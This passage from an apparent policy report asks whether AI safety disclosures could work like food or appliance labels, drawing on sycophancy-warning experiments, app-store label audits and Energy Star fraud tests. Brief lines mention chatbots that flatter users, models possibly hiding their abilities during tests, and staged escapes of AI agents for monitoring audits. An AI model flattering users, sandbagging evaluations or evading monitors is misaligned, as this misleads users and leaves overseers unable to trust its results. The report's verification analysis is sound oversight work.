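The warnings did not reliably change how far people followed the chatbot's advice. Participants who saw them were about as convinced that they had been in the right, and about as willing to apologize or make amends, as those who saw no warning. A small benefit remains possible, because the plausible range for people's belief that they were right includes a drop of 0.20, which exceeds the 0.15 that the researchers had set beforehand as the smallest effect that would matter. Three of the researchers now work for Microsoft or Google DeepMind, which might prefer not to display such warnings, though the team registered its analysis in advance.

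The warnings slightly reduced people's willingness to return to the chatbot, which is the experiment's closest measure of product choice. But people reported this just after the chat and had no other chatbot to choose. The warnings also didn't change how understood and cared for people felt, which may be why the flattery still worked.

Flattery may also appeal to users less than these researchers assume. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 people to make various decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give away. Some participants consulted an ordinary chatbot, which raised 63% more arguments for the user's first inclination than against it. Others consulted a chatbot instructed to flatter more. People found the more flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. They were also slightly less willing to use it again, though that last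 difference could be due to chance.

Conlon and Schwardmann think users already expect some flattery and discount it. If so, most users would learn little from a warning, just as they would from a sugar warning on regular cola. People who rarely use chatbots seemed easier to mislead, so they might learn more.

The other recent experiment on AI warnings provides almost no reliable evidence. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), Todkar collected 378 ratings from 52 people who read short advisory texts. The position of a disclaimer made no significant difference to how much people felt it had influenced them. But people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for the highest-rated version, so the question can't have measured what it was meant to. The study also used 24 versions of the texts, so each received only about 16 ratings on average.

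### Choosing between imaginary products

In a choice experiment, people pick between invented products, and researchers work out from many such choices how much each feature counts. Zhu, Stroud and colleagues, in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, showed 340 American patients pairs of labels for a smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. These differences between the labels changed the chance that patients would prefer to use a device:

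| Difference on the label | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A doctor checks the results | +17.9 |
| The label describes the AI's advantage over usual care | +15.6 |
| High accuracy instead of low | +14.9 |
| A regulator has approved the device | +13.3 |
| The maker looks for faults in advance instead of reacting to them | +0.7 (could be chance) |

The last row is discouraging for AI developers' safety frameworks, which consist largely of procedures like these. But every label in the experiment described some safety procedure, so patients might still have rejected a device that had none. They may also not have known which procedure was better. Accuracy is easier to judge, but high stated accuracy raised acceptance by 21.4 points among patients who read health information well and by only 7.7 points among those who didn't.

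Regulatory approval had the largest effect on trust, at 19.3 points. Patients seem to trust a device more when they know someone competent has checked it, and a self-reported disclosure cannot give them that assurance.

Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, asked 829 people in four countries to choose between AI systems that promised different ethical principles. Privacy ranked first of 11 principles, followed by fairness and transparency, and avoiding harm ranked fifth. The differences were modest. The researchers estimated that about 56% of people would choose a system that promised privacy over an otherwise identical one that promised solidarity, the least popular principle. About 54% would choose a system that promised to avoid harm over the one that promised solidarity. Participants paid nothing for the principles, which would presumably have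 influenced their choices less if they had come at a price.

Participants gave more weight to avoiding harm when the system would help with their own medical treatment, and less when it assessed a loan or taught a course. Scharowski and colleagues (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, likewise found that labels had a larger effect on people's trust in AI and willingness to use it when the stakes were high. Both results suggest that people look for safety when a mistake would hurt them.

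Only one of these experiments, Zou's *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), included a price. It offered 1,999 American users a series of invented subscriptions. A promise that no human would read the user's conversations raised a plan's chance of being chosen by 11.6 percentage points, and each extra dollar a month lowered it by about one point. Zou estimates that this promise was worth $11.20 a month to users, compared with $6.46 for answers without advertising and $2.97 for a promise not to train the model on their conversations.

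Zou didn't include any information about safety, and nobody had to pay these sums. Her results do show that AI users care about some promises a disclosure might contain, at least when those promises are short and concern them personally.

Her survey also shows that trust and use can differ widely. Among people who ranked both Anthropic's Claude and ChatGPT for trustworthiness, 59% put Claude higher. Yet ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of all users, and Claude for 7%. This is partly because only a third of users had tried Claude in the past month, but people evidently choose a chatbot for many reasons besides trust.

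### Two controversies in early 2026

In late February 2026, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract for refusing to loosen its safeguards for military use, and OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) describes calls on social media to drop ChatGPT. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) cites estimates from the data company Sensor Tower that American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% in a day on February 28, and that Claude had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time on March 2.

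By the same estimates, ChatGPT had only 2% fewer daily users in the United States than a week earlier. Very few people normally uninstall an app on a given day, so uninstalls can quadruple without much effect on the total number of users. The deal was also national news, and the people who uninstalled ChatGPT did not learn about it from a safety disclosure. President Trump had attacked Anthropic as a "Radical Left AI company", so some of them were probably taking a political side. A technical document on a company's website would probably get far less attention.

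Some customers did leave over the following months. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* follows Americans who were paying for ChatGPT in December 2025. By the end of June, 80.4% of those without a Claude subscription were still paying for ChatGPT, compared with 72.5% of those who had both. Of the people with both, 24.7% had kept only Claude and 5.0% only ChatGPT. A ready substitute may have made it easier to leave, but these customers may also have just preferred Claude. Even before the controversy, ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market had fallen from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

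The other controversy, over xAI's chatbot Grok, seems to have done the product no harm at first. From late December 2025, people used Grok to undress others in photographs without their consent. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a researcher's count of about 6,700 sexualized images an hour over one day. Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) gives Grok 14% of the American market in December and 17.8% in January. (The shares of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok add up to 100%, so they presumably leave out smaller rivals.)

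An analyst told Reuters that the main cause was probably promotion on X, Elon Musk's social network. But the journalist Alex Kantrowitz (2026) notes that downloads surged just as the news about the images broke. Social Media Today reports that they then fell from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April, after X restricted some of Grok's functions to paying users. The timing suggests that the scandal made people aware of the feature, and that some downloaded Grok to use it. An accurate safety disclosure could have attracted users in the same way.

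### Labels that governments have tried

Singapore has come closest to giving AI products a nutrition label. Rajah & Tann Asia's *IMDA Issues Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots* describes an information card that the country's media regulator introduced in July 2026. On the card, a company explains what its chatbot can do, its limitations, its safety measures, how it handles data and where to complain. The scheme is voluntary. Free Malaysia Today's *Singapore in talks with tech firms about adding ‘nutrition labels’* (2026) reports that the minister in charge had said the government might start that way and then see how effective the labels were.

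Nobody seems to have published results on whether info cards change which chatbots people choose, and the design gives some reason to doubt that they will. The card can be a web page or a separate document, according to The Star's *AI chatbot providers urged to display 'info cards'* (2026), so users may never see it when they choose a chatbot. It also describes the product without grading it. According to a page from the digital ministry, MDDI (2026), a member of parliament asked before the card's release how the labels would shape behavior as well as describe the product, and whether the government would also require safeguards such as age checks.

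A voluntary label can also penalize the companies that adopt it. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites 13 experiments in which people trusted others less after learning from them that they had used AI. It also cites a study in which labels on AI-made pictures made people more willing to believe false claims next to unlabeled pictures. If chatbot cards work the same way, a frank card will somewhat reduce users' trust in the company that publishes it, and users may take the absence of a card as reassurance.

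The United States went further with medical AI. A federal rule from late 2023 required makers of certified health-record software to supply a "model card" with any AI tool that makes predictions about patients. The card had to contain 31 items, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). The law firm Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) lists the tool's intended use, known risks, training data and outside validation among them. The readers are hospitals and doctors, who have more time and knowledge than someone installing an app.

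In January 2026, the government proposed abolishing the model cards, and the proposal was still pending in August. One reason it gave was a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The California Attorney General (2026) objected in a letter that the card works like a nutrition label, and HealthLeaders quotes him calling it "one of the most significant guardrails currently in place on a federal level". Neither side seems to have measured whether hospitals with model cards chose better tools. The requirement was only about a year old, so the lack of evidence is a poor guide to its value, but it left the cards easy to attack.

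### Would the conditions for a useful label hold?

The food labels that changed sales gave shoppers a simple fact they hadn't known about a harm to themselves, and there was a close substitute on the same shelf. Chatbot users do have close substitutes. In Zou's survey, four in five had tried a second assistant, and 43% used different ones for different tasks. Their saved conversations and preferences give them a reason to stay with one assistant, though Claude now lets users import memories.

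AI safety has no agreed unit to print on a label, and a system card may report dozens of tests that its author chose. Users often don't know even simple facts about AI products. About 60% of the people in Zou's survey didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations, although more than 80% were concerned about how companies used those conversations. Those who did know took more steps to protect themselves. Knowing may have prompted them to act, or cautious people may be more likely to find out.

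The largest obstacle is that many of the harms fall on somebody other than the user:

| Harm | Who bears it | The user's own reason to switch |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | mostly the user | strong, if the user relies on the answers |
| Staff reading private conversations | the user | strong |
| Flattery | the user and the people around them | weak, since many people enjoy it |
| Undressed pictures of real people | the people in the pictures | none, and some users want them |
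| A cyberattack that a model carries out or assists | the victim and its customers | almost none |

Suppose that one chatbot gives false answers to 8% of questions about medicines, and another to 4%. Someone who asks 50 such questions a year would get four false answers from the first and two from the second, so switching to the second would avoid two false answers a year, whatever anyone else does. Labels showing these percentages could work much like the running cost shown on an air conditioner.

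Suppose a model's weak safeguards create a 1% chance each year of a cyberattack that does $1 billion of damage, which is SB 53's damage threshold for a catastrophic risk. The expected damage is $10 million a year, or 20 cents per user if the model has 50 million users. Even a user who cared about strangers' losses as much as their own would weigh only 20 cents a year against the other differences between products. Participants in Zou's experiment valued a single month without human reviewers at more than 50 times that amount.

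The 20-cent figure overstates what one user can achieve by leaving, because the attacker can keep using the model. The agents in the July attack on Hugging Face were part of OpenAI's own testing, so customers could have influenced them only by reducing the company's revenue. California's law focuses on catastrophic risks, so its disclosures mostly cover the harms that customers have the least private reason to avoid.

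Some people consider harm to others when choosing a product, including, presumably, many of those who left ChatGPT over a military contract. But in the experiment by Carroll and colleagues, sustainability and solidarity, the two principles that most plainly concern other people, came last. Fairness did well, but it can also protect the person choosing, and it mattered most when the AI would assess that person's own bank loan. A disclosure can inform altruistic customers, but there are probably too few such customers to make a developer pay for expensive safeguards.

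### Readers other than the user

The best reply is that AI safety disclosures can be useful even if ordinary users don't read them. A company that buys software for thousands of employees can pay someone to read a system card, and may be liable if the software injures a customer. Employers and schools already choose AI products for many users. In Zou's survey, they provided 72% of the paid plans for Microsoft's Copilot, but only 21% of those for ChatGPT.

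*ONC HTI-1*, a guide to the model card rule, recommends that hospitals demand all the required information before they accept an AI tool. It warns that a hospital takes on more of the risk if the supplier can't provide it. If hospitals follow this advice, doctors and patients can benefit from the card without ever seeing it. But the guide doesn't report how many tools hospitals have refused. Like consumers, businesses also overlook harm to strangers who have no claim against them.

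Insurers and investors have a more direct interest in strangers' losses. An insurer that covers an AI developer against lawsuits pays when the developer's model damages another company, so it has reason to read about containment and monitoring before setting a price. An investor in the developer would want to know about the same lawsuits. But if courts don't hold developers liable, or if the damage exceeds what the developer can pay, insurers and investors can ignore much of the risk too.

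Journalists and officials can act on disclosures even if they have no financial stake. The Midas Project got news coverage of the fact that risk tiers were missing from OpenAI's system cards. State attorneys general can use what a company has published as evidence in court, as California is doing in its suit against OpenAI.

Public pressure also changed Grok while its market share was growing. Reuters reports that after worldwide outrage and official investigations, X stopped Grok's account on the network from producing the images. The separate Grok chatbot continued to make them when asked. This supports the view that officials and reporters can get a company to change its product when customers don't, though they were reacting to pictures that anyone could see on X and needed no disclosure from xAI.

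Developers may also improve a model before they have to publish an embarrassing result, just as Chilean manufacturers took sugar out of their yogurt. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend changing how chatbots behave instead of relying on warnings, for example by having a chatbot ask questions before it takes the user's side. Such a change would protect people who ignore labels.

Pressure from a few careful buyers would protect everyone else only if the developer changed the model for everyone. When a cereal maker changes a recipe, every customer usually gets the new version, but an AI developer could sell a hospital a restricted version of a model and leave the public one unchanged.

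## How app stores, food regulators and appliance testers check labels

Buyers, insurers and attorneys general can act sensibly on a disclosure only if it is accurate, and the accuracy of self-reported disclosures depends a good deal on whether anyone checks them. App stores, food regulators and appliance programs all start from the maker's own report, but they differ in who tests the product, how often, against what standard, and what happens to a maker who fails.

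### What the app stores count

Before a label appears in Apple's store, the developer must confirm in a dialog that the answers are accurate and promise to update them promptly, according to Apple's *App Store Connect Help*. MacRumors quotes Apple as saying in 2021 that it may reject future updates from developers who get the answers wrong, or remove the app if they still don't comply. Google (2021) announced a similar policy, under which it would take enforcement action only against developers who fail to fix a misrepresentation. In both stores, the usual first penalty is therefore having to correct the form. The developer of the game Match 3D corrected its form after Geoffrey Fowler reported that the app was sending an identifier for his phone to more than a dozen companies.

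Neither company's enforcement figures show how many labels it has checked or found to be false. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) reports that reviewers examined more than 9.1 million submissions in 2025 and rejected over 443,000 for privacy violations, or about one in 20. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* (2025) has privacy rules on data storage, sharing, health research, children and location, so many of these rejections may have been unrelated to labels. Developers can also submit the same app several times, so the number of apps rejected is smaller.

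Apple seems to enforce its privacy rules mainly when developers submit an app. Its *2025 App Store Transparency Report* lists the ten violations that most often led it to remove apps already in the store. Fraud is first, with 90,608 of the year's 166,899 removals, and the tenth violation accounts for 158. No privacy rule is on the list, so unless Apple recorded privacy cases under a broader heading such as "Legal", each privacy rule led to at most 158 removals, or about 0.1% of the total.

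Google reports that in 2025 it blocked 1.75 million apps that violated its policies, banned more than 80,000 developer accounts, and kept 255,000 apps from getting excessive access to sensitive data. It runs over 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes, and rechecks apps afterward. However, its review isn't designed to verify labels. The excessive-access figure is the most relevant, but an app with modest access can still have a false label.

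Changes in the totals over time are also hard to interpret. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers* reports 2.28 million blocked apps for 2023 and 2.36 million for 2024. The drop to 1.75 million in 2025 could mean that fewer bad apps arrived or that Google caught fewer of them. To learn whether labels are getting more accurate, a store would have to test a random sample of published apps each year and report the share with false labels; academic audits are the closest substitute.

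### The list that Google removed and restored

The permissions list on Google Play depends less on the developer's honesty than the label does. Google generates the list from the manifest, a file in every Android app that names the permissions the app may need. The developer writes the manifest too, but Android won't let an app use a protected function that its manifest leaves out, so hiding a permission breaks the app.

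In July 2022, when the Data safety form was due, Google removed the app permissions list. It gave no reason, according to Infosecurity Magazine. According to TechRadar's *Google Play Store bringing back Permissions list after outcry*, users feared developers would lie about the data they collected, and the list would let people cross-check the label. Google reversed its decision on July 21, and 9to5Google's *Google Play restores the app permissions list* reports that the list was back by August 31.

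Google Play's permissions list shows only what an app can access, as Slashdot's *Google Play Store Is Bringing Back the App Permissions List* (2022) points out. In a study of children's apps by Alomar and colleagues, 194 of the 7,377 apps tested declared a permission to read the phone's location, but only seven sent its coordinates anywhere during the tests. A user who treated every location permission as evidence of a false label would usually be wrong.

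The list also misses a lot. In the latest versions tested, 652 apps sent the advertising identifier, the most commercially valuable one. Of these, 568 (87%) were built for older versions of Android, which require no permission for it, so the list needn't have shown that they used it. Checking the list is an easy way to decide which apps to investigate, but it can't replace recording the traffic.

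### The security review that developers pay for

Android developers can also pay for an independent security review. They choose a laboratory authorized by Google, and the laboratory tests the app against a published standard from OWASP, a software security non-profit. If the app passes, the developer can display a badge in the Data safety section. The laboratories must meet an international standard for testing.

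This is the most formal check in Google's store, but it is optional, the laboratory works on the developer's behalf, and Google doesn't promise that the check covers the label. An app can therefore earn a security badge and display it beside a false statement about what data it collects, and users could easily take the badge as evidence that the statement is true.

### Drafting the label from the code

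A store that can't check every label could still help developers make fewer mistakes. Matcha, a plug-in for code editors, drafts a Google label from the app's code. It searches for 91 commands that access users' data, 45 that transmit data, and telltale keywords, and it detects 58 third-party kits. When it finds a relevant command, it prompts the developer to explain what data are involved, why the app sends them and what happens to them afterward. The developer's answers stay in the code as notes, and Matcha turns them into a file the developer can upload to Google.

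*Matcha* reports a test in which 12 developers each labeled their own app, first with Google's form and then with the plug-in. Eleven of them corrected errors. They added 74 entries and removed 34, raising the number of declared data types from 52 to 92. Third-party code had caused 78% of the errors. One developer had forgotten adding AdMob, Google's advertising kit, to the app. Another learned that AdMob estimates a user's location from the phone's internet address, even if the app never asks for location permission.

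The researchers had no independent record of what the apps did, so they relied on the developers to judge which label was right. Every developer used Google's form before Matcha, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. A more serious problem is that Matcha gets its information about third-party kits from the suppliers' own advice, which Xiao and colleagues found mostly faulty for iPhone kits. If the advice for Android kits is similarly faulty, Matcha will copy those errors into the labels of developers who trust it.

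Developers also have little reason to use Matcha, and dishonest ones can reject its suggestions. Labeling an app took 30 minutes on average with Matcha, compared with about ten with Google's form, and the more complete label can make the app look more intrusive than a competitor's carelessly labeled app. The researchers suggest that Google verify apps' data practices and show users the results, which would reward developers for being accurate.

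### Stricter rules for children's apps

Google has stricter rules for children's apps. Developers of these apps may not collect the advertising identifier from children, and if children are the main audience, they may use only advertising kits on an approved list. Alomar and colleagues tested whether such rules work by running each of 7,377 apps for ten minutes in 2023 and comparing the results with a 2018 study of 5,855 apps. The share of apps that sent the advertising identifier had fallen from 59% to 8.8%, and the share that sent the phone's coordinates had fallen from 3% to 0.1%.

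The 2018 study covered only apps enrolled in Google's program for families, so the two samples differ. Among the 2023 apps displaying that program's badge, 19% sent the advertising identifier, or 10% excluding data sent only to Google's own measurement service. The improvement is smaller on this fairer comparison, but still large.

Google's rules weren't the only possible cause, since American regulators had also brought cases under the federal children's privacy law. The researchers also had no comparison group of apps for adults. But Google requires developers to use certain settings in third-party kits, and those settings probably helped. The share of apps that identified their users as children to the advertising company Unity rose from 16.5% to 61%. None of the apps that correctly used the equivalent setting in kits from Vungle and Chartboost sent those companies the identifier.

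The labels were much less impressive. The team found 828 apps that sent personal data, and 491 of them had a missing or faulty label:

| Problem with the label | Apps |
|---|---|
| No label at all | 284 |
| Label declared no collection or sharing | 109 |
| Label left out a data type or purpose | 98 |

Of the 544 apps with a label, 207 (38%) had a faulty one. This count is lenient because the team accepted a purpose as declared if the developer had listed it for any kind of data.

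Some developers corrected their labels between the two rounds of tests, possibly because Google was sending warnings with deadlines. In a wider group of apps that sent device identifiers and other personal data, 57 added the missing disclosures, but 41 others deleted their mention of device identifiers and kept sending them. Five developers who had falsely declared that their apps encrypted data corrected their labels but still didn't encrypt the data, so their users were no safer.

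The stricter rules seem to have changed what the apps did more than how accurately developers described it. Google's labels didn't exist in 2018, so the study can't show whether they became more accurate over the same period.

### Twelve packets and a laboratory

American food companies may work out the nutrition figures on their packets however they like, for example from a database of ingredients, but the Food and Drug Administration's labeling regulation defines how to check them. An inspector takes 12 packets, each from a different, randomly chosen shipping case. A laboratory combines them into one sample, so that a single unusual packet is unlikely to decide the outcome, and analyzes the sample by officially recognized methods.

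The regulation allows different errors for different nutrients:

| What the packet declares | Permitted result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Calories, sugars, fat or sodium | up to 120% of the declared amount | a 200-calorie bar may contain 240 |
| Naturally occurring vitamins, minerals, protein or fiber | at least 80% | juice declaring 90 mg of vitamin C must contain 72 mg |
| The same nutrients, if the maker added them | at least 100% | juice declaring 90 mg of added vitamin C must contain 90 mg |

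The limits apply mainly to errors that make a product look better than it is, much as privacy audits count omissions and ignore over-reporting. They are also loose enough that someone who ate 2,000 calories a day according to the packets could be eating 2,400 without any manufacturer breaking the rule. If a food falls outside the limits, the agency can treat it as misbranded, warn the company, and go to court to have the product seized. But it doesn't approve the figures before sale, and most products are never officially tested.

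Independent researchers can run similar tests because anyone can buy the food. In 2011, a team led by Lorien Urban at Tufts University published measurements of 269 dishes from 42 American restaurants. On average, the dishes contained only ten calories more than the restaurants stated, a difference that could be due to chance. But 19% contained at least 100 calories more than stated. The average can be close to correct even when many individual labels are badly wrong, because large portions offset small ones.

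The team then retested 13 of the dishes that had most exceeded their stated calories. These dishes were over by an average of 289 calories in the first test and 258 in the second, so the large errors were mostly persistent and not caused by how one cook happened to prepare a dish. An auditor who can test a product only once can't tell a persistent error from a one-time error.

Restaurants didn't have to follow the labelling rules for packaged food. In a smaller study a year earlier, Urban's team found that ten frozen supermarket meals contained on average 8% more calories than stated, compared with 18% for 29 restaurant dishes. The difference would fit with the packaged food rules making companies more careful, but ten meals is a tiny sample, and a factory can control portions more easily than a kitchen. Neither study compared labels before and after a change in enforcement.

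### The gasoline-powered alarm clock

In 2009, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programs for the US Congress, created four fake manufacturers with websites and rented mailboxes. They then applied for the Energy Star mark for 20 products that didn't exist. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) reports that the program approved 15, rejected two and hadn't responded about the other three when the investigation ended.

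One of the approved products was a gasoline-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. A computer monitor won approval within 30 minutes. Nobody questioned a heat pump that was supposedly more efficient than any on the program's list. Real companies contacted two of the fake manufacturers, wanting to buy their products.

GAO had given the products figures that met the requirements, so the test showed that the program rarely checked manufacturers' claims, not that three quarters of real Energy Star products were inefficient. The program required independent verification for only four of the 20 products. This worked in two cases because Energy Star required verification by a specific firm it had chosen. In another, the investigators avoided verification by falsely certifying that the product met an ozone safety standard, which nobody checked either.

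Officials told GAO that tests of products on sale and self-policing by the industry made manufacturers follow the rules. The investigation hadn't examined either one. Competitors did sometimes report one another. Their complaints led to a 2008 agreement between LG and the Department of Energy on how to test certain LG refrigerators, and then to a lawsuit over whether both sides were following it. A competitor has the expertise to test a product and a good reason to pay for the test, but it has no reason to expose a practice that it also uses. Consumer Reports had found no evidence that self-policing worked.

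The government had agreed to tighten the program before GAO published its results, and the new procedures took effect on January 1, 2011. Manufacturers had to have every new product tested in an accredited laboratory before it could carry the mark. The agencies also expanded their testing of products taken off shop shelves to see whether they still meet the requirements. GAO's *Energy Star* (2011) reports that the program had received about 10,000 submissions under the new procedures by May.

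Some manufacturers complained about the cost of certification and were considering submitting fewer products to the program. Others objected that they had no independent way to challenge a disqualification except in court, and GAO recommended that the Environmental Protection Agency consider creating one. GAO did not measure whether the labels became more accurate. Certifying an imaginary alarm clock would be much harder now because a laboratory needs a clock to test, but that is evidence about outright fraud and provides little evidence about ordinary errors.

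### Spot checks in Europe

European appliance labels rely on the manufacturer's own figures, and national authorities check some models once they are on sale. For a refrigerator, the authority first tests one unit. If it uses over 10% more electricity than declared, the authority tests three more, and the model fails if their average is also more than 10% too high. For example, if a label declares 200 kilowatt-hours a year, the limit is 220. If the first unit uses 225, the authority tests three more. If those use 212, 218 and 221, their average is 217 and the model passes.

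The margin allows for differences between laboratories and between individual units. The rules forbid manufacturers to exploit it by declaring a figure they know is too low, but a manufacturer that declares 5% less than the true figure would probably pass the test.

The European Commission has estimated that 10% to 25% of products don't fully comply with the labeling rules, which wastes about a tenth of the energy the rules could save. Those products include ones with missing labels as well as ones with false figures. The estimate covers the whole market but doesn't come from testing a random sample, so it can't show whether accuracy is improving.

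### What reliable checks have in common

| System | Who tests | How often | Against what standard | If the product or label fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy labels | the store | undisclosed | the store's own definitions | correction first, then rejection or removal |
| Google's security review | a laboratory the developer pays | optional | a security standard, not the label | no badge |
| US food packets | the regulator | occasionally, after sale | 12 packets, with set margins | warning, seizure or court |
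| Energy Star before 2011 | mostly the manufacturer | before applying | efficiency requirement | largely depended on someone reporting it |
| Energy Star from 2011 | accredited laboratory, then tests of products from shops | every new product, and some again later | efficiency requirement | loss of the mark |
| European appliances | national authorities | occasionally, after sale | declared figure plus a margin | the authority can stop sales |

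The stronger systems define the measurement in advance, including how many packets or refrigerators to test, so a maker who fails can't easily dispute the method. The maker doesn't control the testers, who can obtain the product as an ordinary customer would. A maker who fails also faces consequences beyond having to correct the label.

Apps meet some of these conditions well. Anyone can download an app, usually for free, and both stores define what counts as collection. But the definitions depend partly on what happens on the developer's server, which an outside tester can't measure. The stores could still test far more than they appear to, and could penalize developers the first time they publish a false label.

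None of this proves that better checks lead to more accurate labels. GAO's test shows how badly a system can fail without verification, but nobody seems to have measured the accuracy of the same labels before and after a reform. The evidence on children's apps comes closest to such a comparison, but the clearest gains there were in the apps' behavior rather than the accuracy of their labels.

### Certifiers with customers, and products that know the test

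Third-party certification can give laboratories an incentive to be lenient. They want repeat business from manufacturers, and a strict laboratory may lose customers to a lenient one if manufacturers can choose where to go. Accreditation limits how lenient a laboratory can be but doesn't remove the incentive. The program can remove much of it by assigning the laboratory, as Energy Star did in the two cases where its check stopped GAO's investigators.

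A manufacturer that supplies the test sample can send an unusually good one. Even an honest laboratory would then report a result that is accurate for the sample but better than that of the refrigerators customers buy. Testing products from shops solves this problem, so the second half of the 2011 reform matters as much as the certificates.

Even an appliance bought from a shop may behave differently in the laboratory. GAO's 2010 report notes findings that manufacturers could use an appliance's computer controls to manipulate energy test results. A standard test has fixed conditions so that different laboratories get the same result, but those conditions also make the test easy to recognize. European law now prohibits appliances that automatically change their performance under test conditions to get a better result.

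A manufacturer can also get a misleadingly good rating without cheating if the test is unrealistic. The European Union used to rate vacuum cleaners by testing them empty, although many lose suction as they fill with dust. Dyson, which makes bagless cleaners, challenged the label, and a European court annulled it in 2018 because the test didn't reflect normal use.

App developers can change a product after it passes review. In 2025, Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps that had passed as ordinary games or utilities, such as puzzles or calculators, before their developers altered them to commit fraud. A more thorough review before publication would not have caught these apps, because the harmful version didn't exist yet. To catch such changes, someone has to download the app again later, without telling the developer, and repeat the test.

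## How an AI safety disclosure could be verified and enforced

Anyone can buy a refrigerator and measure how much electricity it uses. Outsiders can test some claims about an AI model in much the same way, because the model is on sale too. The evidence for other claims is on the developer's own computers, and for a few claims nobody has a reliable test. This matters for enforcement as well, since a penalty for false statements deters nobody if the false ones stay hidden. Here are some claims that a disclosure might contain, sorted by who could check them:

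| Who could check it | Claim | How |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider using the public product | How often the model guesses when it doesn't know an answer | Ask questions with known answers |
| Outsider using the public product | The public version refuses dangerous requests | Try to make it comply |
| Outsider reading the documents | The system card covers what the framework promises | Compare the two |
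| Auditor with inside access | The company tested before release and published all the results | Read the dated records of every run |
| Auditor with inside access | Staff monitor the company's own AI agents and respond to alerts | Stage escapes and time the response |
| Auditor with inside access | Thieves couldn't easily copy an unreleased model | Try to break in |
| Government tester | What the model can hack with its safeguards off | Set it loose on simulated networks |
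| Government tester | The model can't help someone make a biological weapon | Test it with secret knowledge of such weapons |
| Nobody yet | The model isn't hiding its abilities during tests | No reliable method |
| Nobody yet | The yearly chance of a catastrophe is below a given figure | Too few events to compare it with |

The groups overlap, since an auditor could run the outsiders' tests too, and private firms also measure hacking ability.

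### Repeating a test through the public product

An outsider who repeats a developer's evaluation can use an ordinary account, so the company can't easily prepare a special version of the model for the test. The outsider can also write new questions, so the model can't have memorized the answers in training.

Outsiders can't verify a company's results by testing the public product if it differs from what the company tested. A system card may give results for a model with its safeguards removed, or with more time to work than customers get. If an outsider fails to get dangerous instructions from the public version, the safeguards have withstood those attempts, but the model may still be able to produce the instructions without them. Companies can also close the accounts of people who attack their models, which discourages outside testing unless the companies promise to exempt researchers.

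### How often a model guesses

Outsiders can check some claims about a model, such as how often it guesses. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, introduced a test for this called AA-Omniscience in November 2025. A model can only gain by guessing on a test that rewards correct answers and doesn't penalize wrong ones, and the firm argues that this gave developers a reason to build models that attempt every question. All but three of the models it tested were more likely to answer a difficult question incorrectly than correctly.

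Let *C* be the number of correct answers, *W* the number of wrong ones, and *D* the number of times the model declines to answer. Leaving aside partly correct answers, the guessing rate, which the firm calls the hallucination rate, is

*W* ÷ (*W* + *D*).

In other words, the rate looks only at questions the model failed to answer correctly, and counts how often it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. In autumn 2026, the rates that Artificial Analysis measured for leading models started at 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The highest was 59%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Two invented models with these rates might answer 1,000 questions like this:

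| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Guessing rate | Wrong answers out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 600 | 16 | 384 | 4% | 1.6% |
| Model B | 600 | 236 | 164 | 59% | 23.6% |

The two models know equally much, but a user of Model B gets a false answer about 15 times as often.

Model B's developer could make the model look much better, without lying, by testing it on easier questions. Suppose the model answered 980 of 1,000 easier questions correctly and guessed wrongly on the other 20. Wrong answers would make up 2% of the total, although the guessing rate would be 100%. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing from a claim that a model "hallucinates 2% of the time" unless the developer explains what it counted.

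A low guessing rate isn't enough to recommend a model either. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate on the firm's list, 8%, but judging by its name, it has only 1.7 billion weights (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), which is tiny by current standards. It presumably knows little and often declines to answer. The firm therefore also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Model A would score 58.4 and Model B 36.4, while a model that declined every question would score zero.

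Test settings also affect results. The firm lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 4% with medium effort, but gave it 11% with high effort in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The two tests may also have differed in other ways, but a developer free to choose the setting could probably choose a flattering one.

OpenAI changed its figures for GPT-6 Astra on the day it announced the model. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement and found that it gave Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2% in the early afternoon and 2% by 5:20 p.m. The figure for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4%, so Sol's rate went from about three times Astra's to nearly five times. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the performance available to users. That may be true, but readers would need the questions, settings and scoring rules to judge which figures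 were better. The later figure of 59% comes from a different test of a different version of Astra, so it doesn't contradict either of the earlier ones.

An outsider could verify such a figure in five steps:

1. The developer states the exact version and settings of the model, whether it could search the web, how the company chose the questions, and what it counted as declining.
2. The tester writes new questions of the same kind and difficulty, and keeps them secret.
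3. The tester asks each question several times through an ordinary account, since answers vary.
4. People, or a second model whose work people check, sort the answers into correct, wrong and declined.
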